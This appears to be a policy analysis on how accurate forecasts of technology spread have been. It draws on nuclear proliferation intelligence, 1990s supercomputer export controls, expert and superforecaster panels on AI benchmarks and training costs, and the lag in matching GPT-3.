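According to Yusuf, early forecasters went wrong partly because they looked at technology and paid too little attention to intent. In 1960 the National Planning Association, an American research group, used measures of technical and industrial strength to identify 12 countries that could make plutonium weapons within five years. All 12 may have been able to, but only France, China and India ever built any. McNamara expected more nuclear states partly because he thought the cost of making weapons would fall by a factor of two to five. Pilz, Heim and Brown similarly argue that falling costs let more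 actors afford a given AI capability. A forecaster who knows which actors could afford a technology still has to work out which of them will want it.

The agencies also made large errors in the other direction. Five days before the first Soviet nuclear test in August 1949, an American report still gave mid-1953 as the most probable date. But every country that eventually built nuclear weapons had appeared on the lists of suspects, so forecasters were much better at identifying which countries might build them than at predicting when.

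Estimates of quantity could be even less accurate. In 1957 American intelligence expected the Soviet Union to have up to 500 long-range missiles in place by mid-1961, but it had four. The CIA's *Watching the Bear* describes a bias among analysts towards the most plausible worst case, because they thought an underestimate could bring disaster while an overestimate would only waste money on extra defences.

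Some of the overestimates may have helped to prevent what they predicted. McNamara's memorandum compared how nuclear weapons would spread with and without a test ban, and the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union agreed to a partial ban the same year. *Separating isotope facts from fallacies*, a comparison of American, British and West German intelligence, says that fear of an Indian bomb was a primary American motive for creating the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. If the treaties and American security guarantees kept some countries from building weapons, a sound forecast of what would happen without those measures could still look wrong.

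### A better score for the same agencies

Miller (2021), in *Learning to Predict Proliferation*, rates the agencies much more highly. The study draws on nearly 200 American assessments of other countries' nuclear intentions between 1957 and 1966, and finds that close to 80 percent of the testable ones were correct. An assessment counted as correct if the agencies gave an event better than even odds and it happened, or worse than even odds and it didn't. Miller set aside another 54 assessments because words such as "could" and "might" made them impossible to score.

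The agencies' accuracy improved sharply, which the average does not show. They were right 39 percent of the time in 1957, 56 percent in 1958 and 92 percent in 1960, according to the study's online appendix. By the study's counts, a rule that always predicted restraint would have been more accurate than the agencies in 1957–58 (58 percent against 49) but much less accurate in 1960–66 (64 percent against 87).

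Miller concludes that the agencies learned from their early failures. The other explanations tested in the appendix do not fit well. Kennedy made proliferation a higher priority, but only after forecasts had improved in 1960. The first American spy satellites arrived in 1959, but they concentrated on countries such as China, India and Israel, while accuracy improved most for American allies in Europe and for Japan. The agencies' forecasts had not become vaguer either. Learning is therefore the most plausible explanation, though mostly by elimination.

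Other scholars disagree about which kind of error is typical. Koch's *Weapons grade* reports that the political scientist Alexander Montgomery sees a decades-old pattern of overestimating nuclear threats. Alex Bollfrass, who compared Western intelligence services' Cold War estimates, wrote in Good Authority that since the 1960s, underestimates of a country's progress had been ten times as common as overestimates. He calculated that American and British estimates were right well over 90 percent of the time.

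These findings can all be true, because the scholars counted different things. Yusuf includes outside experts and looks at headline predictions of how many countries would have the bomb by a certain date. Miller scores each statement about each country's intentions, so the agencies get credit for correctly judging that Albania did not want nuclear weapons. Miller's default period was ten years, which is a lenient standard. In his data, assessments with a more specific time frame were about 34 percentage points less likely to be correct, other things being equal, which fits Yusuf's finding that the dates were the weak point.

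The direction of error also varied by period. Of the 22 errors Miller's appendix records for 1957–58, 18 were predictions of nuclear ambitions that did not exist or never appeared. Of the 21 errors in 1960–66, 13 were in the opposite direction. This is a much smaller imbalance than Bollfrass found, but he was judging how far programmes had advanced. A forecaster can name too many countries and still underestimate the ones that are building a bomb. American intelligence did both in 1963. It repeated McNamara's list of eight, and it expected China to have no highly enriched uranium ready before 1966, although China used that material in its October 1964 test.

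Even a single forecast can be hard to score. *Separating isotope facts from fallacies* describes a 1969 British report that predicted India would not develop a nuclear capability within five years. India's test came five years and four months later, so the prediction was literally correct, but a minister who had relied on it would have felt badly misled.

### Statistical models and specialists

Political scientists have also tried to predict proliferation with statistical models of many countries at once. Montgomery and Sagan (2009), in *The Perils of Predicting Proliferation*, found five problems in this work:

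- The dates when nuclear programmes began and succeeded are ambiguous, and researchers rarely check whether their findings survive a different choice of dates.
- The models leave out important influences such as prestige and bureaucratic power, and use poor measures of others, such as the nonproliferation regime.
- Researchers often choose methods and data sets for convenience, when the question should determine the choice.
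- Some findings only repeat what people already knew or believed.
- Some findings ignore or gloss over data that are crucial for policy.

They use the 1999 Kargil war between India and Pakistan to show the danger of relying on ready-made data sets, and warn against hastily applying statistical results to policy. Miller's study does well on the first point, since its share of correct assessments falls only to 75 percent when it uses another scholar's record of which countries pursued weapons and when. Anyone who codes the spread of AI will face the same difficulty with dates, because a company may run a model internally months before releasing it.

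People rarely record probabilities and score them decades later. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues did so in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, using forecasts from 13 people in 1988 and 34 in 1997. Participants gave the probability that each of 21 candidates would declare itself a nuclear power, with at least one verifiable test, within 5, 10 and 25 years. Fifteen participants were specialists in nuclear matters. In 1997 the researchers also asked about secessions and border changes.

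In forecasts about nuclear weapons, the specialists had an average Brier score of 0.034 and the others 0.057 (lower is better). Both groups overestimated the risk, but the specialists did so by less. When the specialists gave a country better than even odds of acquiring nuclear weapons, they were wrong 23 percent of the time, compared with 45 percent for the others. In forecasts about borders, the specialists scored 0.097 and the others 0.092, not a significant difference.

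This evidence is encouraging but limited. Only three countries (India, Pakistan and North Korea) changed their nuclear status in the period, so the more than 2,600 forecasts amount to very few independent tests. Tetlock and colleagues say they chose slow-moving questions to give the forecasters a reasonable chance. Still, the difference between the two subjects is a reason not to assume that expertise in one subject carries over to another. An engineer with a good record of forecasting chip output may have no special insight into whether a government will let its companies buy foreign chips.

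### How to test an analogy

Officials who have no good model of a new technology usually compare it to an old one, and sometimes the comparison is built into the word they use. In 1961 the strategist Albert Wohlstetter applied the biological term "proliferation" to nuclear weapons. Pelopidas (2011) argues in *The Oracles of Proliferation* that the word suggests cells dividing by themselves and leaves no room for political choice. People who think this way remember the countries that surprised them by building a bomb and forget those that surprised them by giving one up. "Diffusion" has a similar weakness, since molecules spread through a gas without anyone deciding to send them.

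A single precedent is easy to find and misuse. When the US Environmental Protection Agency approved an oil refinery at Eastport, Maine, it relied on the record of Milford Haven in Wales, the most comparable port it could think of. Critics pointed out that Milford Haven had not operated long enough to prove anything. In 1996 a supertanker ran aground near Milford Haven and spilled 70,000 tonnes of oil.

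Green and Armstrong (2004) tell that story in *Structured Analogies for Forecasting* and propose a more disciplined procedure. An administrator writes a short, neutral description of the target situation and recruits experts, preferably five or more. Each expert lists as many similar cases as possible, notes how each resembles and differs from the target, rates the similarity from 0 to 10, and says which outcome the case suggests for the target. The administrator, rather than the experts, then makes the forecast by applying a fixed rule, such as choosing the outcome suggested by the highest-rated case.

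Green and Armstrong tested structured analogies on eight real conflicts, including a nurses' pay dispute, a hostile takeover and a quarrel between two countries over a dam. They disguised the conflicts where necessary and offered three to six possible outcomes for each. Random guessing would have been right 28 percent of the time. Experts were right 32 percent of the time using unaided judgement and 46 percent using structured analogies. Those who thought of at least two analogies on their own and had direct experience of the closest one were right 60 percent of the time. Discussing the problem with colleagues did not make their forecasts more accurate.

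The method did better in seven of the eight conflicts, but the experiment had weaknesses. The researchers did not assign experts to the two methods at random. They also moved anyone who could not think of an analogy into the unaided group, which might have left the better-informed people in the analogy group. This is less of a concern because the people they moved were slightly more accurate than the rest of the unaided group. Finally, the questions were about what people in a dispute would decide, which is similar to forecasting how a government will respond to an export ban but not to forecasting how many chips a factory will make.

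The choice of comparison class can determine a forecast before anyone looks at the details. Tetlock and colleagues counted five changes of nuclear status among 42 country questions over 25 years, a rate of 12 percent. Had they asked about all 200 or so countries each time, including Iceland and Fiji, the rate would have been little more than 1 percent. An analyst should therefore write down the rule for choosing cases before looking at how they turned out. This is difficult with historical cases because most analysts already know the outcomes, but one person could write the rule and another apply it. A rule such as "every American export control since 1949 on a civilian product with military uses" would include controls that worked, failed or have been forgotten.

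An analogy also has to yield a prediction that could turn out false. "AI chips are like supercomputers" yields no prediction until someone specifies which features matter and what should follow from each.

### From supercomputers to AI chips

The table sets the computers of the 1990s beside AI chips and asks whether the earlier experience supports a prediction about the later one.

| Feature | Computers in the 1990s | AI chips | Does the lesson carry over? |
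|---|---|---|---|
| Makers | Many American firms, often selling through dealers; weak foreign rivals | Nvidia dominates outside China; Huawei leads the Chinese makers | Partly: there are fewer American firms to police, but a stronger foreign supplier |
| Speed of improvement | Chip performance doubled about every 18 months | A new generation every year or two | Yes: a fixed speed limit goes out of date |
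| Quantity needed | Perhaps four to ten machines for a weapons programme | Tens of thousands of chips to train a leading model | No, for training; perhaps, for running a finished model |
| Linking ordinary machines | Slow networks restricted clusters to certain tasks | Slow links hinder training across distant sites, but new methods need less traffic | Only for rules aimed at large sites |
| Computing power a use requires | Roughly fixed for a given military task | Falls for a given level of performance, rises for the leading models | Yes for old capabilities, no for a lead |

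The largest difference is in the number of machines or chips needed. AI chips do badly on most of the six factors the Stanford team used to judge controllability. They are small, buyers can resell them and add more later, and makers ship them in the millions through server companies. By the 1995 test they might well count as uncontrollable. But a weapons laboratory that needed five computers could defeat the old controls with five illegal purchases, while a developer that needs 50,000 chips and smuggles in 5,000 is still 45,000 short. For training, a forecast should therefore estimate what share of the required chips will get through. Running a finished model for a few users takes far fewer chips, so a small number of smuggled chips may be enough.

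Training spread over many sites is the modern counterpart of the cluster. The chips at each site use their share of the data to calculate corrections to the model, which all the sites must then combine. For a model with 100 billion parameters at two bytes each, one full set of corrections is 200 gigabytes, which takes 160 seconds to send over a link of 10 gigabits per second. If each training step needs 10 seconds of calculation and the sites exchange corrections after every step, the chips are idle 94 percent of the time. If each site works alone for 500 steps before the exchange, the idle time falls to about 3 percent. These figures are only illustrative, but researchers have published methods that work on this principle. However, the copies of the model diverge between exchanges, so the model may learn less from the same amount of calculation.

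The clusters of the 1990s could get round the limit on single machines because no rule covered their parts. This precedent suggests that developers today could get round rules aimed at large data centres by dividing their work among small ones. It doesn't suggest that they could similarly get round a cap on all the chips a country may buy, because dividing the work doesn't reduce the number of AI chips it needs. That could change if chips outside the cap become good enough.

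An analyst could turn this into a forecast with a resolution criterion. One example is that, by the end of 2028, a developer will document a training run in which no site held more than 1,000 H100-equivalents, and the resulting model will match the best open-weight model of a year earlier on a named test. The forecast needs the limit on site size because large companies can already join big data centres with fast private cables, which is little evidence of what a developer could do with small, hidden ones.

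The computing power a task requires also changes differently now. The Stanford team expected the range of workable limits to narrow as improvements in ordinary machines raised its lower end. With AI, better algorithms also reduce the computation needed for a given performance, so the upper end falls too for an existing capability. Meanwhile, the leading developers keep using more computation for their newest models. The supercomputer precedent is therefore a good reason to doubt that chip controls can keep a known capability from a rival for long, but a much weaker reason to doubt that they can help preserve a lead.

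### From nuclear weapons to AI

The most common error in the nuclear forecasts was to assume that countries able to build a bomb would do so, when most of them decided against it. AI has ordinary commercial uses, and companies that can afford a better model usually want one, so it would be a mistake to discount every forecast of AI's spread because Kennedy's nuclear forecast was too high. The nuclear experience is more relevant where a government discourages its own companies from buying a product they are able to get.

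The nuclear analogy is of little use for open-weight models, because a model's weights can be copied at almost no cost, while every new bomb needs its own uranium or plutonium. The analogy fits chips better, since they are physical goods and the factories that make them are hard to build. Yusuf finds that outside help was a major factor in the spread of nuclear weapons over the long term. The equivalent for AI would be foreign chips, foreign chipmaking tools and rented computing power, so a forecast based only on what a country can make for itself is likely to be too low.

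Bollfrass found that intelligence estimates were better where international inspectors applied stricter rules. They were worse for programmes that relied heavily on imports, even though goods that cross borders leave records. Western agencies were watching the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan when he began buying nuclear equipment abroad, but they still underestimated Pakistan's progress. If the same holds for AI, estimates of the computing power a country has built up from imported and smuggled chips will be less accurate than estimates for countries that let outsiders count their chips.

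## How accurate expert panels have been on AI and computing power

Forecasts about AI benchmarks and the cost of training models can be checked much sooner than nuclear forecasts, whose record took scholars decades to assemble. Since 2021, several groups have asked organised panels to make such AI forecasts. The panels have mostly expected slower progress than developers achieved, whereas nuclear forecasters usually expected weapons to spread faster than they did.

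In mid-2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a professor of machine learning, asked professional forecasters to predict the best scores on two benchmarks. For MATH, a set of competition problems, they expected the best model to get 12.7 percent right by June 2022, according to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), and many considered anything above 20 percent extremely unlikely. The actual score was far out in the upper tail of their forecasts. Steinhardt ran a second contest for 2023, and the professionals' forecasts were again too low. This time he also scored his own predictions. The best MATH score, 69.6 percent, fell at his 41st percentile, meaning he had given a 41 percent chance to a result that low or lower. On MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, the result fell at his 66th percentile.

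Sarma and colleagues report that machine-learning researchers were better calibrated by the second year, while superforecasters (people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting tournaments) kept underestimating progress. *The AI Risk Spectrum* draws on the same contests but says experts were further off than the superforecasters. A larger tournament in 2022 allows a better comparison of the two groups.

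### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran this tournament from June to October 2022. It recruited 169 people, roughly half of them superforecasters and half experts on AI, nuclear weapons, biological threats, climate change or existential risk in general. They worked in teams, exchanged written arguments and revised their forecasts over four stages. According to the institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, participants could earn bonuses for persuasive arguments and for predicting what others would forecast. The institute wants to learn whether people who predict their colleagues' views well also make accurate forecasts about distant events, which nobody can score yet.

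Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, found that four months of discussion did little to persuade either side. The participants most worried about AI gave extreme forecasts only for the long run, so early results could do little to settle the argument.

By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had known answers. The institute published the scores that September in *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. The table gives the probabilities each group assigned to four AI results that later occurred, as listed in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

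| Result | AI experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-level performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

If each row is scored as a yes/no question, the average Brier score is about 0.58 for the experts and 0.82 for the superforecasters. Both are worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by answering 50 percent every time. But all four results depended largely on how fast language models improved, so they are closer to one independent test than to four.

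The participants were too optimistic about some other technologies. For the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity, the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 a kilogram and the climate experts' was $3.50, but the actual cost was $7.50. Participants also expected machines to capture at least 30 times as much carbon dioxide from the air as the machines actually did. In both fields the specialists predicted faster progress than the superforecasters, which made the specialists more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate. Part of the AI experts' advantage may therefore have come from optimism about their own field.

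Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public. But individual participants failed to beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. Taking the median of the forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, which was probably enough to beat the no-change rule but not the trend rule. The simple rules had an advantage because many questions were about slow-moving quantities or rare events that didn't happen, but a no-change forecast would have failed badly on the AI benchmarks.

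### The largest training run

The tournament also asked how much developers would spend on computing power for the largest AI experiment by the end of 2024. The superforecasters' median was $35 million. The experts' median was $60 million, but few AI specialists answered, so many of these experts specialised in other fields. Hadshar compares the forecasts with Epoch AI's estimates in *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, and reports in a companion article that by 2023 Epoch AI already put the cost of the largest run at about $60 million. The superforecasters' median was therefore too low at least a year before the deadline, and the experts' median allowed for no further growth.

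Their forecasts of growth in spending were also low. The superforecasters' medians imply that spending would double every 8.4 years after 2024 and reach only about $300 million in 2050. Epoch AI's extrapolation of past spending gave growth of 34 to 91 percent a year, while the superforecasters' range was 6 to 11 percent and the experts' was 6 to 20 percent.

The teams' written arguments help explain the error. Several forecasters thought training costs had been stuck at around $10 million for some years. Others pointed to cost-cutting at Meta and Google, or expected a shortage of training text to keep models small. One team noticed that an earlier trend implied a training run costing $0.2–1.5 billion in 2021, far more than any model it knew of, and concluded that cost growth had flattened out.

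Extrapolating a trend from the same figure would also have failed. At Epoch AI's fastest rate, $10 million in October 2022 grows to only about $41 million by the end of 2024. The forecasters needed a better estimate of current spending as much as a better growth rate. The question also counted unreleased models, but in their written arguments the forecasters paid little attention to the possibility that a developer was keeping its most expensive run private.

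The same problem affected forecasts of the price of computing power. Participants forecast the lowest retail price of a given computing speed by the end of 2024, and by 2023 Epoch AI's estimate of that price was already outside the superforecasters' 90 percent interval. Some participants had used old data and unknowingly predicted prices higher than those already available.

Bolder forecasts weren't necessarily more accurate. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the foundation Open Philanthropy, predicted a $1 billion training run by 2025, but two years later she thought this less likely. In 2023, $1 billion was still more than ten times what Epoch AI estimated the most expensive run to date had cost.

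Participants on the public forecasting site Metaculus predicted the amount of computation rather than its cost. Metaculus' *What will be the maximum compute (in petaFLOPS-days) ever used in training* had several deadlines, one of which resolved at 321,000 petaFLOPS-days, or about 2.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The crowd forecast displayed with that result has a median of about 17,000, roughly one-nineteenth of the actual figure, and an upper quartile of about 37,000. Metaculus still gave the crowd a positive baseline score, but this is a very weak test because it only requires doing better over time than someone who spread probability evenly across the whole range.

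Discussion may have made the experts' spending forecasts worse. The experts initially forecast much higher spending for 2030 than the superforecasters did, then lowered their forecasts after exchanging arguments. If spending keeps growing at close to the rate Epoch AI measured, their original forecasts will be more accurate than their revised ones.

### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute began a standing panel of AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers, economists and superforecasters, who receive new questions every month. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* describes the fourth survey, which ran from 20 November to 20 December 2025 and covered infrastructure and capability.

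The infrastructure question was about the total capacity of the world's hyperscale data centres, meaning those of at least 100 megawatts. The International Energy Agency put it at 36 gigawatts in 2024 and projected 62 to 108 gigawatts by the end of 2030. The median expert forecast 92 gigawatts, the median superforecaster 86 and the median member of the public 83. The experts' figure implies growth of about 17 percent a year. All three medians are well inside the agency's range, so the panel mostly confirmed a forecast that officials already had. The first deadline, the end of 2026, has not yet passed.

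The capability forecasts could be checked much sooner. They were for the best score on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark. The median expert predicted 14 percent for 2026 and 33 percent by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33 percent, matching the median expert's forecast for five years later. The institute concluded that the median expert was substantially underestimating progress. Forecasts varied widely, however, and a quarter of the superforecasters had predicted at least 60 percent by 2030.

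The panel's forecast was wrong, but by less than it appears, because the question had a weakness. A reader pointed out in a comment below the institute's article that the hard set contained only 15 problems. GPT-5.2 had solved five of them. When the panel answered, the four leading models had solved one each, and three between them. By that count, GPT-5.2 added two problems to those AI systems had already solved.

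With so few problems, luck also matters. A model with a true success rate of 20 percent would solve five or more out of 15 about one time in six. If six such models took the test and their results were independent, the chance that at least one would reach 33 percent is about two in three. The forecast question uses the highest score on any version of the problem set, and the platform changes the set regularly, so a lucky result still counts even if later models do worse. A trial run with existing models would have revealed this problem before the survey. The institute could then have asked for the average over several sets, or for the score of a named developer's best model on one fixed set.

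A question's wording can distort the answers as well as the scoring. When the Forecasting Research Institute asked members of the public about the risk of human extinction in odds ("1 in …") instead of percentages, their estimates were about a million times lower. An employee wrote in the comments on the institute's announcement that the size of the effect had surprised the staff. Experts with settled views are probably less susceptible, but nobody had tested that. A small trial that randomly gives each half of the group a different version of a question would reveal such a problem with little effort.

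### Backtesting a trend line

If simple trends are hard to beat, an official still has to choose which trend to extend. Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, backtested six methods of predicting benchmark scores. Two of them go directly from a model's release date, or from the computation used to train it, to its score. The other four first predict a general measure of ability. That measure is either PC-1, a single number summarising a model's results on many benchmarks, or its Elo rating on Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare two models' answers and pick the better one. The method that the team eventually used for its forecasts has two steps:

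rating = a × date + b

score = σ(c × rating + d)

Here σ(x) = 1/(1 + exp(−x)), an S-shaped curve that keeps the score between 0 and 1. The researchers fitted a and b to models that set a record when they appeared, and c and d to all models.

The backtest divided 38 models into four groups by release date. Each method was fitted to the first group to predict the second, then to the first two to predict the third, and so on. The table gives the root-mean-square error for the leading models, a measure of typical error that gives extra weight to large misses. An error of 0.1 is ten percentage points.

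| Route to the score | Starting from training computation | Starting from release date |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 0.119 | 0.125 |
| Through Elo rating | 0.197 | 0.095 |
| Through PC-1 | 0.105 | 0.082 |

Forecasts based on release date were more accurate than those based on training computation on both two-step routes, perhaps because release date also reflects better algorithms. The team chose the route from release date through Elo rating, although it was only the second most accurate, because nearly every leading model has an Elo rating, while many lack the benchmark results that PC-1 requires.

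It then forecast how AI agents, which use software tools to carry out multi-step tasks, would score by January 2026. The forecast for SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems, was 54 percent for a model in a simple setup and 87 percent for one in the best public setup. The forecasts for Cybench, a test of cybersecurity skills, were 55 and 66 percent. The forecast for RE-Bench, which covers AI research tasks, was 0.73, where 1 is the expert baseline. For comparison, AI Digest's *AI 2025 Forecasts* (2025) lists 0.66 as the median result of skilled engineers given eight hours.

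The target date for the SWE-bench forecast has passed, but the forecast is hard to score because results depend heavily on the setup. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33 percent of the problems in the team's simple setup and 62.2 percent in the best public one. A result of 70 percent in January 2026 would have fallen between the two forecasts, so both critics and defenders could have cited it as support.

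The benchmark was also faulty. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of it, which The Decoder covered in *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*. The auditors examined 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4 percent of them, about 82 problems, had tests that reject correct solutions. The full set has 500 problems, so a model that always wrote correct code might score only about 84 percent, below the forecast of 87. The auditors also found that leading models had been trained on some of the problems, so a higher score might reflect memorization.

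Pimpale and colleagues acknowledged the limits of their method. Some of their test periods were as short as two months, so a typical backtest error of ten points is weak evidence about forecasts made ten months ahead. They had fitted the curves mostly to models that improved through more training, and warned that models that use more computation to reason about each answer might progress faster. Their 95 percent interval for when agents would match the expert baseline on RE-Bench ran from August 2025 to May 2033, which is too wide to help set a threshold. They compared the six methods only with one another, so their results cannot show whether an expert panel would have done better.

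### Overconfidence and vague words

The people who receive these forecasts also make their own, often by intuition. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, Friedman's survey of some 2,000 national security officials, found an average Brier score of 0.280. About two-thirds of the officials would have done better by answering 50 percent to every question, and 96 percent would have done better by being less certain every time. The statements they rated more likely were true more often, but overconfidence cancelled out the benefit of that knowledge. Their overconfidence was worse for predictions than for questions about current facts, though the predictions may also have been harder.

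Friedman gave some of the officials a short text about the overconfidence of earlier groups. They spent an average of two minutes on it. They scored 0.274, compared with 0.291 for officials who had not seen it (lower is better). Nearly all of the improvement came from greater caution. The survey couldn't test whether the effect lasted.

The officials were also too ready to agree with whatever statement they saw. Friedman asked half of them how likely it was that one terrorist group had killed more civilians than another, and the other half the reverse. Across 280 such pairs of questions, the two average answers added up to 110 percent instead of 100. A ministry that asks only "How likely is China to match this chip by 2028?" may therefore get too high a number. It can instead ask half of its panel how likely China is to fall short and compare the answers.

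An earlier study by David Mandel and Alan Barnes found that Canadian intelligence analysts were underconfident across 1,514 forecasts. Moving such forecasts towards 50 percent would make them worse, so officials should base any correction on the forecasters' own record instead of assuming they are overconfident.

Some agencies avoid false precision by using words instead of numbers, but this can be dangerous. Before the Bay of Pigs invasion in 1961, the US Joint Chiefs of Staff privately put the plan's chance of success at about 30 percent, but told President Kennedy in writing that it had "a fair chance". He took this to mean the odds were good. *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, by Friedman, Baker and colleagues, recounts this episode and measures how much accuracy is lost when forecasts are expressed in vague language, using 888,328 forecasts of world events from a tournament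 held between 2011 and 2015.

Rounding each forecast to the middle of one of two broad categories, roughly "likely" and "unlikely", made the average Brier score 31 percent worse. With three categories, corresponding to low, moderate and high confidence, it was 12 percent worse. With the seven phrases that American intelligence agencies now recommend, it was only 0.7 percent worse overall, but 6 percent worse for superforecasters.

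Rounding forecasts to broad categories such as "unlikely" hurts the best forecasters most, because they make meaningful distinctions near 0 and 100 percent. If a forecaster gives an event a 2 percent chance and it doesn't happen, her score is 0.0004, where lower is better. Rounding her forecast to 25 percent, the middle of "unlikely", raises the score to 0.0625. An official deciding whether to restrict a chip also needs to know whether "unlikely" means 2 percent or 40 percent.

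Friedman and colleagues simulated verbal forecasts by rounding numerical ones and did not test how readers interpret real phrases. Their forecasters looked only 76 days ahead on average, while a chip limit may depend on conditions two years away. Precision may matter less over that period, but a numerical forecast can at least be scored.

### What a panel adds to a trend line

The trend is a better starting point than a panel when a quantity has a long, reliable record and no change in the rules is expected. The 2022 tournament gives no reason to think that even a good panel's median forecast will beat it. A panel can help when the data are disputed or when an upcoming decision could break the trend. For example, extrapolating past chip sales cannot predict whether a government will forbid its companies to buy more. Panels can also help choose between trends. Before the 2022 tournament, one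 analysis found that the computing power used in the largest training runs doubled every 3.6 months, while a later one with more data gave about six months. Over two years, these rates imply growth by factors of about 100 and 16.

It makes sense to show panel members the latest measured value and the trend forecast, then ask each of them how far the result will depart from the trend, and why. This would have shown the tournament's forecasters that their prices were out of date. It might also make panel members stay too close to the trend, so the organisers should collect a first answer before showing them the trend. They can later score the panel's departures from the trend separately to test whether the experts improved on the trend forecast.

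When experts disagree, the median of their answers is a sensible default. The team that won the 2011–2015 tournament gave more weight to forecasters with better records, then moved the combined probability closer to 0 or 100 percent. This last step can help when each person holds a different piece of the evidence, because the average is then too cautious, but it is risky when all the panelists rely on the same few reports about a factory.

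In the 2022 tournament, forecasters' accuracy on short-run questions had almost no correlation with their beliefs about long-run risks, so good short-run scores cannot establish who is right about 2050. The overall results also don't justify giving experts more or less weight than superforecasters. The AI specialists did better on four closely related AI questions, which is a reason to give them somewhat more weight on benchmarks but hardly enough reason to ignore the other forecasters.

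Organisers also need to know who joined the panel and who stayed. Readers of the institute's announcement noted that 51 percent of the tournament's experts dropped out, compared with 19 percent of the superforecasters. They also noted that 42 percent of the experts had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, which is unusually concerned about risks from AI. Agreement among these people is weaker evidence than the same agreement among people recruited from different circles, though they may have been right.

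Forecasts from panellists with a financial stake need more care, because one extreme answer can shift the panel's mean. Suppose nine panellists estimate the chance that a foreign supplier will match an American chip within two years. Their answers range from 0.2 to 0.4, three of them are 0.3, and the mean and median are both 0.3. If one of the three who answered 0.3 works for the chip's exporter and says 0.9 instead, the mean rises to 0.37 but the median stays at 0.3. The median doesn't give this protection when half the panel works for exporters. In that case, an official can publish the median with and without the interested members, and ask those members for facts that auditors can check, such as orders received and chips delivered, instead of their probability that controls will fail.

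## How long others take to match a leading model, from GPT-3 to the restricted models of 2026

Forecasting panels mostly expected the best AI systems to improve more slowly than they did. An official who wants to restrict access to a model also needs to know how long other developers will take to match it. GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI made public in May 2020, is a well-documented case.

### GPT-3 and the models that followed it

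*Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, Ben Cottier's study for Rethink Priorities, examines how the ability to build models like GPT-3 spread. Cottier spent about 500 hours on it and consulted about 30 experts. The study covers nine models up to late 2022, including GPT-3. Cottier classed seven of them as "GPT-3-like", meaning that they used all their parameters for every piece of text, were trained to predict text, and took at least 10²³ FLOP to train.

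DeepMind took seven months to produce a better model than GPT-3, and Meta took 23 months to match it with a model whose weights outsiders could get. The table also gives two other dates from the same study that could equally well mark the end of the lag.

| Event | Date | Months after GPT-3's publication |
|---|---|---|
| DeepMind finished Gopher, a better model | December 2020 | 7 |
| DeepMind published its paper on Gopher | December 2021 | 19 |
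| Meta offered researchers the weights of OPT-175B, about as good as GPT-3 | May 2022 | 23 |
| Anyone could download a clearly better model | Not by 15 November 2022 (Cottier was 90 percent confident) | More than 29 |

By mid-2021 DeepMind had already overtaken OpenAI, but an outsider couldn't have known this. The figure of seven months runs from the publication of OpenAI's model to the completion of DeepMind's. Cottier estimated that OpenAI had held back its paper for four months, so the time between the two finished models was at least 11 months.

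The 23-month figure depends on how close to GPT-3 a model had to come to count as equally good. Cottier set the cutoff at 2 percent, which he called somewhat arbitrary. OPT-175B was about 2 percent less accurate than GPT-3 on average over 14 benchmarks, so it would have failed with a cutoff of 1 percent. Researchers also needed Meta's approval to download it. They needed approval to download GLM-130B too, a model that Tsinghua University and the Chinese start-up Zhipu announced in August 2022 and that Cottier thought was probably better than GPT-3. Zhipu, now also known as Z.ai, was again among the followers in 2026.

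Cottier estimated the computing cost of the final training run at $12 million for GPT-3, with a 90 percent interval of $5 million to $33 million, and $1.7 million for Meta's OPT-175B. Including failed attempts and preliminary experiments raised the estimates to $49 million and $6 million. Better chips explain much of the difference, since Meta's were up to six times as efficient. These estimates are rough, and Pilz and colleagues cite a figure of at least $4.6 million for training GPT-3, just below the bottom of Cottier's range.

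Computing power was the main obstacle for most followers, and expertise came next. DeepMind and Google had plenty of both, but until they read OpenAI's paper they didn't realize how much more useful a much larger language model would be. Cottier estimated that without OpenAI's papers, other developers would have needed another six months (90 percent interval of one to 18 months) to discover this, but nobody can test that estimate because OpenAI did publish.

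Running a finished model cost far less than building one. Cottier calculated that anyone with the weights of BLOOM, an openly available model similar in size to GPT-3, could generate 150 million English words in a day for about $240 of computing. OpenAI would have charged about $4,000 for the same amount of text from GPT-3. An official who wants to know who could misuse a model therefore has to watch for released weights at least as closely as for the next company able to train such a model.

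### What Cottier expected next

Cottier described his predictions as low to medium confidence, but he attached numbers to several. He was 70 percent confident that Google, DeepMind and OpenAI, then the three leading developers of language models, would become more secretive about their results. They probably did. Pilz and colleagues note that OpenAI published details of GPT-2's architecture, data and algorithms in 2019 but almost none for GPT-4 in 2023. Cottier set neither a deadline nor a measure of secrecy, but if the prediction counts as correct, its Brier score is (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09.

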